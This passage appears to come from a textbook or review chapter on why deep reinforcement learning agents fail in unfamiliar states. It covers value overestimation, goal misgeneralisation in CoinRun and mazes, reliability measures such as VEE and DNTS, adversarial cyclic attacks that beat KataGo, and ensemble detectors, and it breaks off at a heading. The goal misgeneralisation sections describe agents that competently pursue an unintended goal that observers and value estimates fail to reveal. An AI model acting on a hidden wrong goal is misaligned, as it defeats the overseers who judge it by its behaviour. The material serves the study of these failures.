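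Suppose an agent has five actions, each truly worth 10, and each estimate is 9 or 11 with equal probability. The estimates are right on average, but DQN's training target uses the highest one. This is 11 unless all five are low, which has a probability of 1 in 32, so the highest estimate averages about 10.94. Training then copies this excess into the estimate for the previous state, and from there into the one before that. According to *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Thrun and Schwartz explained this bias in 1993 as a by-product of approximating the values.

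Overestimation can occur even when the game involves no chance. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that estimation errors from any source can make the highest estimate too high. In one example, they fitted curves to perfectly accurate samples of the values of ten equally good actions. The curves were still wrong between the samples, and the highest curve overestimated their value. Unfamiliar states lie between or beyond the samples by definition, so their estimates can have the same error.

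Their remedy, double DQN, uses one network to pick the best action and another to evaluate it. If the two networks' errors are independent, the second gives a fair estimate of an action that the first overrates, and the average in the example returns to 10. In practice, the second network is an older copy of the first, so their errors are related. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that double DQN doesn't remove all estimation error.

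During training, an agent partly corrects its overestimates by trying the overrated actions, getting less reward than predicted, and lowering its estimates. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes how an agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't make these corrections, because it can't try actions. Its errors about untested actions persist and spread to other estimates, and it confidently prefers actions missing from its data. A trained game-playing agent has a similar problem in any state it never visited. If it has stopped learning, its estimates stay the same however badly a game goes.

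However, the agent in Witty and colleagues' experiments already used the double method, so this bias is unlikely to fully explain the overestimates. A simpler explanation may be that the network gives an altered board roughly the value of the familiar one, and so overestimates as soon as the agent starts playing badly. For example, rewards in their version of Amidar are never negative, so an agent that stands still gets a return of zero, and any positive prediction is then an overestimate. If this is right, the bad play explains the size of the error, rather than the error explaining the bad play.

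More varied training corrects the value estimates for the states it adds and for others the network treats as similar, but leaves estimates for other states unchecked. This applies to both PPO and DQN.

### Levels that leave several games possible

In many games the screen shows everything a player needs to know, but an agent trained on only 200 levels may be unable to tell what the screen means in a new one. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates this with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. It learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so the map is the better strategy there. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the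 windows.

Ghosh and colleagues treat this as a problem of hidden information. In a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent can't see the whole state. In their "epistemic POMDP", the hidden part is which game the agent is playing. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be what the training levels revealed, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be one of the games that remain possible, each with its own probability. One of these games is drawn at random at the start of each episode, and the agent isn't told which. The expected return of a policy on new levels is then

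$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\big]$$

where $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is its return in game $\mathcal{M}$. This holds if the probabilities assigned to the games before training were sensible.

Suppose a level has two doors and a mural that indicates which one leads out. The agent has learned to read the murals in all its training levels, but a new mural is less clear. Given what the agent has seen, there is an 80% chance that the new mural means the left door and a 20% chance that it means the right. A wrong door brings the agent back with nothing changed on the screen, and the level ends after 100 tries.

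| Strategy in the new level | Average number of wrong tries |
|---|---|
| Always take the left door | 20 |
| Toss a fair coin each time | 1 |
| Take the left door two times in three, at random | 0.8 |
| Take the left door, then the right if that fails | 0.2 |

The fixed choice has the best chance on the first try, but in one new level out of five it fails 100 times in a row. Trying the doors in turn works best, but the agent has to remember its last attempt. Without memory, it does best by choosing partly at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that, for repeated guesses, the ideal probability of choosing each door is proportional to the square root of the chance that it is the right one, which gives 2 to 1 here. Ordinary training would never teach either strategy, because in the training levels the agent has already learned which door is right. It never has to recover from a wrong choice and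 would only lose reward by choosing at random.

Ghosh and colleagues ran a similar experiment with pictures of clothing. The agent had to name the item and could keep guessing until it was right. When a DQN agent guessed wrong, it repeated the same answer. Two other versions did equally well in training but better than the DQN agent on new pictures. One guessed randomly after its first mistake, and the other tried the answers in order of likelihood. Repeating a failed action may also be why the ProcGen agents in Miner got stuck when they always took the most probable action.

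How randomly an agent acts has to depend on its epistemic uncertainty, because it should experiment in an unfamiliar maze but walk straight through one it knows. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere therefore doesn't solve the problem. LEEP, a method proposed by Ghosh and colleagues, trains four PPO agents on different random samples of the training levels and penalises each for straying from their combined policy. The combined policy gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. On new levels, LEEP beat ordinary PPO in three of four ProcGen games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball) and matched it in BigFish.

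Training on more levels reduces the ambiguity, and training on very few can be counterproductive. With only 50 levels of Maze, the ordinary PPO agent got worse on new levels as it trained, and ended up performing worse than the random policy it started from. But any finite set of levels may leave some uncertainty, and an agent that never faced uncertainty in training has had no practice acting under it.

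### Small errors that add up

Games are long, so even a rare mistake becomes likely. If an agent has a 1% chance of a slip at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one slip in 100 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

A slip can take the agent somewhere it has little experience, where further slips are more likely. If the agent always recovered immediately, a 1% chance of a slip at each step would lead to an average of one slip in 100 steps. Suppose instead that after the first slip the chance rises to 10% per step and stays there. The agent then makes about 4.3 slips in 100 steps on average, although its error rate on its usual route is still 1%.

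Jiang and colleagues compare this to a known problem in imitation learning, where an agent copies an expert. The expert rarely makes mistakes, so the agent sees few examples of how to recover from one, and its own small errors take it further from anything it has seen. A reinforcement learning agent can have the same problem once it becomes good at the game, because it then rarely visits bad positions and gets little practice at escaping from them.

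Compounding errors make the other faults worse. An agent that relies on a false cue may do well until its first mistake, and one that has memorised a route hasn't learned how to continue after leaving it. Varied training helps if it includes bad positions and gives the agent time to play on from them. The agent learns much less about recovery from new levels in which it always plays well. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues favour exploration. Their method, EDE, steers the agent towards states where several value predictions disagree. Among methods that choose actions by their predicted values and don't learn a model of the game, EDE was the first to match the best results of the time on new ProcGen levels.

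### Skilled play towards the wrong goal

An agent can also keep its skills in an unfamiliar state and use them to pursue the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun. In the standard game, the agent starts on the left, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin that is always at the right-hand end. The researchers trained a PPO agent on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

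The reward was correct, since the agent got points only for the coin. But in training, going right got as much reward as going for the coin and was apparently easier to learn. Similarly, an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze game, the agent needed keys to open chests but got a reward only for opening the chests. It trained in mazes where keys were scarce, and when keys were plentiful it collected far more than it could use.

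In this kind of failure, the agent acts competently but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues argue that this requires training that is varied enough to teach robust skills, but in which a simpler goal always coincides with the intended one. Without the variety, the agent would memorise moves and get stuck in a new level. Generating thousands of CoinRun levels prevents memorisation, but if the coin is at the end of every level, the extra levels only make the agent better at reaching the end.

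To an observer, this looks like good play. The agent jumps over obstacles and avoids enemies, and while the coin is in its usual place, nothing in its behaviour reveals that it has the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues also calculated the probability that a path through a small grid came from a goal-seeking agent. Agents heading for the right cell and the wrong cell both scored 0.9999, while an agent that got stuck scored 0.07.

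The agent's value estimate doesn't reveal the problem either. In 950 CoinRun images, the estimate was high near the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. The estimate also didn't reliably indicate what the agent was pursuing. In a version where the agent could pass through the end wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases.

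Varied training works here if some levels separate the two goals. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level were enough to make an agent go for coins anywhere. How much variation is needed depends on the game. In the cheese maze, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

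Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose reaching the cheese earns 1 point, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner still earns at least 99% of the best possible average, so training that gets within 1% of the best score can't rule it out. Their alternative is to train against the agent's regret. For a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, this is

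$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

the best expected return available in that level minus the return the agent can expect. A corner-seeking agent has high regret in exactly the rare mazes where its goal is wrong. If an adversary always picks the levels with the highest regret, the agent will see those mazes again and again until it learns to go for the cheese. The paper proves that a policy that nearly minimises its worst-case regret must be nearly optimal under any mix of the available levels.

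Real training only approximates this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested it in three kinds of maze and varied the share of levels that distinguished between the goals. Ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels needed a share of about 10% in two of the mazes and 1% in the third. Regret-based methods usually worked with smaller shares, and the most advanced one succeeded at every non-zero share tested, down to 0.001%, when it had the exact best return for each level. Without that information, it did worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys and chests, because it had to estimate the best return from the agent's attempts, and the agent rarely did well on the distinguishing levels. The approach also needs a reward that is correct in unusual levels and a way to find or create those levels.

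Designers who can't rule out a wrong goal might at least try to predict it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again on a second object. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores, even though training did not require consistent preferences.

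The agents' preferences depended on their whole training history, so more varied training of this kind doesn't simply replace an old goal with a new one. Features of the first object stayed attractive after the second round of training, and reversing the order of the two rounds could change the result considerably. If both objects were red, for example, the agent valued redness more and learned less about the second object's shape.

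Shape generally mattered more than colour in these mazes. But in an earlier test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so designers can't assume that one kind of feature will always matter more. Brown and Young predicted their agents' choices from the training history, using a simple model of how the appeal of each feature changes during training. The model also worked for kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to, but only in small mazes where the possible goals were coloured shapes the researchers had chosen.

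## Measuring reliability in the current state

Druce and colleagues chose two measures to help an operator judge their Amidar agent in the current state. The value estimate error (VEE) compares the return the agent predicts with the return it then gets. The distance to nearest training sample (DNTS) uses the network's internal features to measure how far the current state is from the nearest state in the agent's training record.

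### Value estimate error

For Witty and colleagues, the VEE is the signed error at a single state, which is positive when the agent predicts too much:

$$\mathrm{VEE}_\pi(s) = \hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)$$

They measured this in addition to the reward because a low reward may only mean that the state is hopeless. If the enemies have cornered the player and no policy could earn another point, an agent that predicts a return of about zero has judged the position correctly, but you can't tell that from its reward of zero.

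Druce and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity. They take the error at every step from the current one, $N$, to the end of the game at step $T$, drop the signs, and add the errors up. With $R_t$ as the return the agent actually gets from step $t$ onward, this is

$$\mathrm{VEE}(N) = \sum_{t=N}^{T} \lvert \hat q(s_t,a_t) - R_t \rvert$$

Suppose a game has three steps left, and the agent earns one point on the first and nothing after that. To keep the arithmetic simple, later rewards count in full ($\gamma = 1$).

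| Step | Prediction | Reward | Actual return | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | +4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | +3 |

At the first step, the signed error is +4 and the sum of absolute errors is 11.

The sum covers the rest of the game, so it includes errors a few steps later even when the estimate in the current state is correct. But it doesn't show whether the predictions were too high or too low. Predictions of 1, 0 and 0 followed by returns of 5, 4 and 3 would also give 11, although an agent that does better than it predicts is much less worrying than one that does worse.

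The sum also depends on how long the game lasts. An agent that plays well for another 500 steps and is off by 0.1 at each step has a VEE of 50, compared with 11 for the agent in the table, which fails almost at once. This matters in Amidar, where games on the altered boards often ended early. Dividing the sum by the number of steps would remove the problem.

Chance can also make a perfectly informed agent look unreliable. In the variant of Amidar where a dash past an enemy succeeds seven times in ten, the best possible estimate for a dash worth one point is 0.7. The actual return is either 1 or 0, so the error (estimate minus return) is −0.3 or +0.7. Over many dashes the errors average zero, but their absolute values average 0.42. The definition by Witty and colleagues avoids this problem because $v_\pi(s)$ is already an average.

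Druce and colleagues interpret a low VEE as a sign that the network tends to understand its environment. This interpretation is too generous, because an agent that correctly predicts its own bad play also has a low VEE.

### The return comes too late

Calculating the VEE requires the actual return, which is unknown until the game ends. Druce and colleagues obtained it by running each game forward to its end. They note that this can't be done in real time, so an operator has to use a substitute.

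Druce and colleagues suggest adding up the errors in the agent's predicted returns up to the current point instead of from it, but leave testing this to future work. These errors can't yet be fully calculated, because the return from an earlier state includes rewards that have yet to arrive. If rewards come at a steady rate in a long game and $\gamma = 0.99$, then 37% of a state's return is still outstanding after 100 steps and 5% after 300. A reasonably complete figure therefore describes a state from several hundred steps ago. It could still expose a slow failure, such as an Amidar agent that predicts a high return and then stands still for 300 steps. But it gives no warning when an agent that has been doing well enters a state it can't handle.

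**One-step prediction error.** After each move, the agent has received a reward and made a new estimate, so its old estimate can be checked against those:

$$\delta_t = \hat q(s_t,a_t) - \big(r_t + \gamma\, \hat q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big)$$

DQN's training tries to shrink this quantity, which is available one step later. It can be tiny even when the estimate is badly wrong. In the three-step game above, the first prediction was too high by 4, but the one-step error was $5-(1+4)=0$ because the next prediction was too high by the same amount. The error was $4-(0+3)=1$ at the second step. It rose to 3 at the last step, where the game ended and there was no further estimate, but by then it was too late to do anything.

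Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied this cancellation in detail. If $\Delta_t$ is the error of the value estimate at step $t$, then in a game without chance

$$\delta_t = \Delta_t - \gamma \Delta_{t+1}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that overestimates the value of every state by 100 has a one-step error of only 1 in every state. With the same $\gamma$, when the average size of the one-step error is 1, the average size of the value error can be anything from about 0.5 to 100.

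The one-step error is even less reliable when unfamiliar states are involved. Suppose the training data contain one state but not the state that follows it, and neither leads to any reward, so both are worth 0. If a network estimates 99 for the first and 100 for the second, its one-step error is $99 - 0.99 \times 100 = 0$. The error is 0 only because the estimate for the familiar state agrees with an estimate that nothing has corrected.

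Fujimoto and colleagues found the same effect in five simulated robot-control tasks. They trained networks to predict the returns of a fixed expert policy, using data from the expert or from noisier versions of it. One training method minimised the one-step error directly. Another, closer to DQN's, moved each estimate towards a target that it held fixed for a while. On the noisiest data from the humanoid robot task, the direct method reached a mean squared one-step error of 0.07, but its value estimates were off by 63% of the average true value. The DQN-like method had a one-step error of about 484, but its estimates were off by 10%.

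More encouragingly, average one-step error and average value error were strongly correlated when the data came from the expert itself and the networks being compared were trained by the same method. But those were averages over whole datasets, and an operator has to judge a single state that may be unlike the training data. A large one-step error is a reason to look more closely, but the operator can't assume the value estimate is accurate just because the one-step error is small.

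**Simulated play from a saved state.** The most direct substitute is to save the current state, let a copy of the agent play on from there in a simulator, and record the return. If the game involves chance, the returns from several copies can be averaged. Fujimoto and colleagues estimated true values this way.

In standard Amidar, one simulated game would be enough, because the real game will go the same way unless the operator steps in. Few other settings are this predictable. The simulator has to be accurate and fast enough to finish before the decision is due. It also has to include the other players and make them play as the real ones would, or it will compute the return for a different game.

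If these conditions hold, the VEE becomes less important because the operator can use the simulated return to see how well the agent will do. The VEE is then useful only for judging whether the agent's own estimate was accurate and might be useful when there is no time to simulate. Cutting the simulated games short saves time, but the missing rewards then have to come from a value estimate, which brings back the original problem.

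### Distance to the nearest training sample

Calculating the DNTS requires only the current state, the network and a record of the states the agent encountered in training, so it can be done without knowledge of the future.

Comparing the current screen with each training screen pixel by pixel is simple but misleading, as Druce and colleagues explain. If two Amidar boards are identical except for the player's position, the pixels differ only at the two places where the player appears. As long as those places don't overlap, the pixel distance is the same whether the player has moved a short way or right across the board. Pixel distance also depends too much on appearance. A slightly lighter background changes nearly every pixel without changing the game, while filling one segment changes only a few pixels but was enough to ruin the Amidar agent's play.

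Druce and colleagues therefore compare feature embeddings, the lists of numbers the network computes just before its output layer. Training shapes these features to help predict returns, so they may reflect differences that matter in the game. If $\mathcal F(s)$ is the embedding of state $s$ and $S_{\text{train}}$ is the set of stored training states, then

$$\mathrm{DNTS}(s) = \min_{s' \in S_{\text{train}}} \lVert \mathcal F(s') - \mathcal F(s) \rVert_2^2$$

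For example, suppose a network has two features and two stored training states, at (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the current state is at (3, 4). The squared distance from the current state is $(3-1)^2 + (4-0)^2 = 20$ to the first stored state and $(3-0)^2 + (4-2)^2 = 13$ to the second. The DNTS is the smaller of the two, 13.

A DNTS of 13 is only meaningful relative to a baseline, such as the DNTS values the same agent produces in its normal game. DNTS values also can't be compared between agents. If one network's features were all ten times larger and its output weights ten times smaller, it would play identically, but every DNTS would be 100 times larger. The result also depends on which states the record contains. A DQN's replay memory discards old experience, so a state from early in training may look unfamiliar even though the agent once learned from it.

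#### What a short distance guarantees

In a standard DQN, the output layer computes each action's value as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Two states with the same features therefore get the same value estimates, and the agent makes the same move in both. A DNTS near zero means that the agent's estimates are almost the same as those it would give some training state, but they may still be wrong.

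The main weakness of the measure is that it can't distinguish states that differ only in something important that the network ignores. Suppose that in the key-and-door corridor from *Bad Habits*, the network represents the cell beside the door as (9, 0) whether or not the agent is carrying the key. An agent that arrives without the key has a DNTS of 0, because it arrived there with the key many times in training. The state therefore counts as familiar, even though the agent fails there.

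A long distance can also be misleading, because the DNTS counts every feature equally, whatever weight the output layer gives it. Some features may react strongly to a harmless change but hardly affect the network's choice of action.

#### Evidence that distance tracks failure

Witty and colleagues linked failure in Amidar to distance from the training states, measured in the network's last-layer features. They plotted these distances separately for each kind of altered board and found large distances for the two most damaging changes, moving the player and filling segments.

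This comparison between kinds of alteration shows that the more harmful ones tended to produce more distant states. An operator needs to know how often the distance would identify the individual states where the agent was about to fail, which the comparison doesn't measure.

Druce and colleagues took the idea of feature distance from an image-recognition paper, *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers* (Mandelbaum and Weinshall, 2017). The method in that paper finds the training images closest to a new image in feature space and checks whether they have the label the network predicted. Each neighbour is weighted by $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is its distance from the new image, so closer neighbours count for more. The confidence score is the share of the total weight that belongs to neighbours with the predicted label.

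Suppose the network says "cat", and the nearest training images are two cats at distance 1 and a dog at distance 2. The score is

$$\frac{2e^{-1}}{2e^{-1}+e^{-2}} \approx 0.84$$

If all three images were 10 units further away, the score would still be 0.84, because the extra distance cancels out. So this score measures whether the neighbours agree, while the DNTS measures only the distance to the nearest one. The DNTS would be low even next to a training state where the agent always died. The tests of the original score are therefore only indirect evidence for the DNTS, but they show how well suited a network's features are to measuring distance.

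Mandelbaum and Weinshall tested how well the score separates correct predictions from wrong ones on three sets of images, and compared it with entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its output over the possible labels. The figures below are the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores would give 0.5.

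| Image set | Ordinary network: entropy | Ordinary network: distance score | Specially trained network: entropy | Specially trained network: distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.833 | 0.789 | 0.837 | 0.853 |
| STL-10 | 0.806 | 0.798 | 0.786 | 0.824 |
| SVHN | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.907 | 0.925 |

The specially trained networks had an extra training goal of placing images with the same label close together and images with different labels far apart. With these networks, the distance score beat entropy on all three sets. With ordinary networks, it did worse than entropy on two sets and no better on the third. The Amidar agents used ordinary networks in this sense, because DQN's training doesn't reward the network for arranging its features so that distances are meaningful.

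The method is practical, since Mandelbaum and Weinshall could cut the stored training examples to 5% of their original number without losing performance. But it requires access to the network and its training data. Ensembles of networks and other detectors of unfamiliar states have different requirements.

### Reading the two measures together

Druce and colleagues combine the two measures because each is ambiguous alone. An agent may have a low VEE in a state it has met many times and still be brittle, or it may misjudge a state very unlike its training even though it has learned something general. The table sets out the four combinations. "High" and "low" are relative to the agent's normal game, since neither measure has a natural threshold.

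| DNTS | VEE | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The agent's prediction was sound in a state its network treats as familiar | That the agent will cope with a small change, or that it plays well |
| High | Low | The agent's prediction held up away from its training | That it will do so in other unfamiliar states, or that it plays well |
| Low | High | The network treats the state as familiar and the prediction is wrong | That the agent is safe because the state looks familiar |
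| High | High | The agent's prediction failed in an unfamiliar state | That the agent has learned nothing general |

A high DNTS with a low VEE is the best evidence of generalisation in the table, but the strength of that evidence depends on the return. If the agent predicted 18 points and got 17 on a board its network represents very differently from those in training, it has probably learned something that carries over. If it predicted 0 and got 0, it may have been stuck. A single correct prediction could also be luck, so the pattern has to hold over many states.

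A low DNTS with a high VEE has several possible explanations. The network may be ignoring something in the state, as in the corridor with the missing key. The estimate may have been poor for the training states as well. In a game with chance, the agent may just have been unlucky, in which case the estimate needs no correction. Replaying the game repeatedly from the same state would reveal this, because errors caused by luck would average out.

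When both are high, it is sensible to distrust the agent in that state and similar ones. How much this counts against the agent overall depends on the state. A failure after one segment has been filled counts heavily against it, whereas few people would expect an agent to cope with a board full of new lines.

The operator can distinguish all four combinations only after the game or a simulation, because during play they have the DNTS and the agent's prediction but not the actual return. A low DNTS could therefore mean either the safest case or the one where the network has failed to detect something important. A high prediction doesn't help the operator tell which, since the Amidar agent's predictions were also too high when it was failing.

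### A superhuman Go program that misjudged its chances

A much stronger agent might be better at recognizing when it is losing than the Amidar agent, which was a fairly small network trained on one board. One test comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human player. Its network estimates the probability of winning from each position. The program then looks ahead through possible continuations and evaluates those with the network too.

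In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent, or adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won 97% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges certain large ring-shaped groups of stones. The strategy is called a cyclic attack after the ring shape.

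For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%. Its actual chance against this adversary was about 3%, so the estimate was about 96 percentage points too high. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the decisive capture, and in some games it swung wildly before settling on a loss. The adversary's own estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

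Neither of the easier-to-compute substitutes for the VEE would have helped much here. Go gives no rewards before the game ends, so earlier predictions can't be checked against rewards during play. The one-step error stays close to zero while the estimate stays at 99%, then jumps when the game is already lost.

Looking further ahead, which is a partial form of simulated play, did help KataGo judge the decisive positions more accurately. But the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Simulating whole games might not have fixed this either, because a copy of KataGo playing the other side may overlook the same danger. KataGo learned to predict the results of games against itself, but the actual return in a two-player game depends on the opponent, so a value estimate that is accurate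 against one opponent can be badly wrong against another.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The original adversary won none of 50 games against one of the resulting networks. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against that network when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

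Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence after more training, along with two others, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained an adversary against each defended program.

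| Defence | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against attacks they had been trained on. After the nine rounds, KataGo won most of its games against every earlier adversary. A separately trained adversary still beat KataGo 81% of the time when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% of the time when KataGo examined 4,096. So the defence made new attacks harder without removing the weakness behind them. People can easily handle the variations between these attacks, but what the networks learned from one attack didn't carry over smoothly to the next. The vision transformer also misjudged cyclic positions on boards as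 small as 11 by 11.

Ju, Wu and colleagues did better with a mixed design that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. It reduced the mean squared error in recognising circular patterns from 2.58 to 1.07, and the attack's probability of success from 70% to 24%. Those tests used 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. The experience of Tseng and colleagues suggests that an adversary trained against the new design might succeed more often.

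In July 2026, the KataGo project published its first official release to support transformer models, which it describes as stronger than all the earlier ones. Strength in ordinary games doesn't show that the new models can resist cyclic attacks, because KataGo was already far stronger than any human when it was losing to those attacks. *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated Go Magic interview with KataGo's creator, includes circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

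KataGo's estimates are still useful in ordinary games, where the errors are much smaller. But the adversary steers the game into positions that rarely arise otherwise, and there the estimates were unreliable when a warning was most needed, despite their good average record.

It is unclear whether a distance measure would have given that warning. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. Activity in the earlier layers was similar for both, but a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. The network's activity therefore reflected the ring, even though its evaluation of the ring was wrong. Determining whether the DNTS would have been high would require measuring how far such positions lie from those in KataGo's training games.

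## Detecting unfamiliar states while the agent plays

Like the DNTS, some other detectors work without knowing how the game will end. They use additional trained networks and raise an alarm when those networks disagree about a state or wrongly predict how the game will respond to a move.

### Disagreement between value networks

A single Q-network's estimate doesn't show how much experience it rests on, but a group of networks, known as an ensemble, can. For a DQN agent, the method works as follows:

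1. Create several Q-networks with different random starting weights.
2. Train all of them on the same game, usually giving each a different random sample of the agent's experience.
3. During play, compute every network's estimate for the action the agent is about to take.
4. Measure how far apart the estimates are, and raise an alarm if the spread exceeds a threshold.

In familiar states, training has moved all the networks towards the same returns. In unfamiliar states nothing has done this, so the estimates still depend on each network's starting weights and its sample of experience. The spread is therefore a measure of epistemic uncertainty. With $K$ networks, the usual formula is the variance of their estimates:

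$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat q_k(s,a) - \bar q(s,a)\big)^2$$

where $\bar q(s,a)$ is their average. Suppose five networks estimate the value of a move on the normal Amidar board at 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2. The average is 10 and the variance is 0.02. On a board with one segment already filled, they give 3, 6, 11, 14 and 16. The average is still 10, but the variance is 23.6.

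Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues ran an early test of this idea in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their agent learned to walk from the left half of a small grid to a goal in the right half, and they tested it with the two sides swapped. To save computing power, they used one network with ten output layers instead of ten full networks. Throughout training, the outputs disagreed more on the mirrored grid than on the original, so a threshold on this disagreement could have distinguished the two grids.

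In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) then set an alarm threshold and counted the mistakes. They used a similar grid and LunarLander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. They moved the grid's start and goal, or the landing pad, progressively further from their training positions. The threshold was the average disagreement in training plus one standard deviation. This is quite low, since about 16% of familiar states would set off the alarm if disagreement followed a bell curve.

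They scored the detector by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unfamiliar states that trigger an alarm, and is 1 for a perfect detector. On the grid, the ensembles scored between 0.674 for the smallest change and 0.958 for a much larger one. The best score on LunarLander was 0.903. A more useful finding for an operator is that the agent's return fell as the disagreement rose, at least when averaged over 30 games for each layout.

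Dropout produces several estimates from one network, which takes less computation than an ensemble. It switches off a random selection of the network's units during both training and play, so repeated runs on the same state give different answers. The variance of those answers replaces the variance across the ensemble. Dropout did poorly in both studies. In 2019, the dropout networks at first showed more uncertainty on the mirrored grid, but this reversed as training went on. In 2020, their F1 scores on the grid ranged from 0.020 to 0.738, with no apparent relation to the size of the change.

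### Separating inexperience from chance

Networks that predict only an average return can't show how much of the uncertainty comes from the game itself. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues have each network predict an expected return and a variance around it. The average of the predicted variances is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, which comes from the game, and the variance of the expected returns across the networks is the epistemic part. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes a related method in which each network predicts the whole distribution of returns.

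The Amidar variant with randomly turning enemies shows why the split matters. Suppose the agent earns one point if it dashes past an enemy successfully and zero if it fails, with no later rewards. If a network estimates the chance of success as $p$, its predicted variance is $p(1-p)$.

| Board | Five networks' estimates of success | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
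| With a new vertical line | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Both boards have an average estimate of 0.7 and a total uncertainty of 0.21. Only the epistemic part of that uncertainty shows that the estimate for the second board is a guess.

A detector also has to work on inputs far from the training data. Charpentier and colleagues trained DQN agents on LunarLander and two simpler control tasks, then replaced the agents' input with random noise. Ensembles and dropout were poor at detecting the noise, while two methods whose uncertainty provably grows with distance from the training data detected it very well.

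One of these, the posterior network, estimates how densely the training states fill the part of feature space around the current state. It converts the density into an amount of relevant experience, $n$, and blends the network's prediction with a deliberately vague default:

$$\text{result} = \frac{1 \times \text{default} + n \times \text{prediction}}{1 + n}$$

The default has a weight of 1% when $n$ is 99 and 99% when $n$ is 0.01, where the reported uncertainty is high. The density depends on the network's features, so this method, like the DNTS, can't detect a difference that those features leave out.

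Sedlmeier and colleagues tested their ensembles on valid game states with things in new places, whereas these ensembles were tested on noise that no game would produce. No theory guarantees that the networks in an ensemble will disagree about unfamiliar inputs, and they may all extrapolate in a similar way. An evaluator therefore has to test an ensemble on the kinds of unfamiliar state the operator is likely to meet. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a plain ensemble also requires a lot of computation. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that it is still difficult in practice to get deep networks to represent epistemic uncertainty reliably.

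### Moves with surprising results

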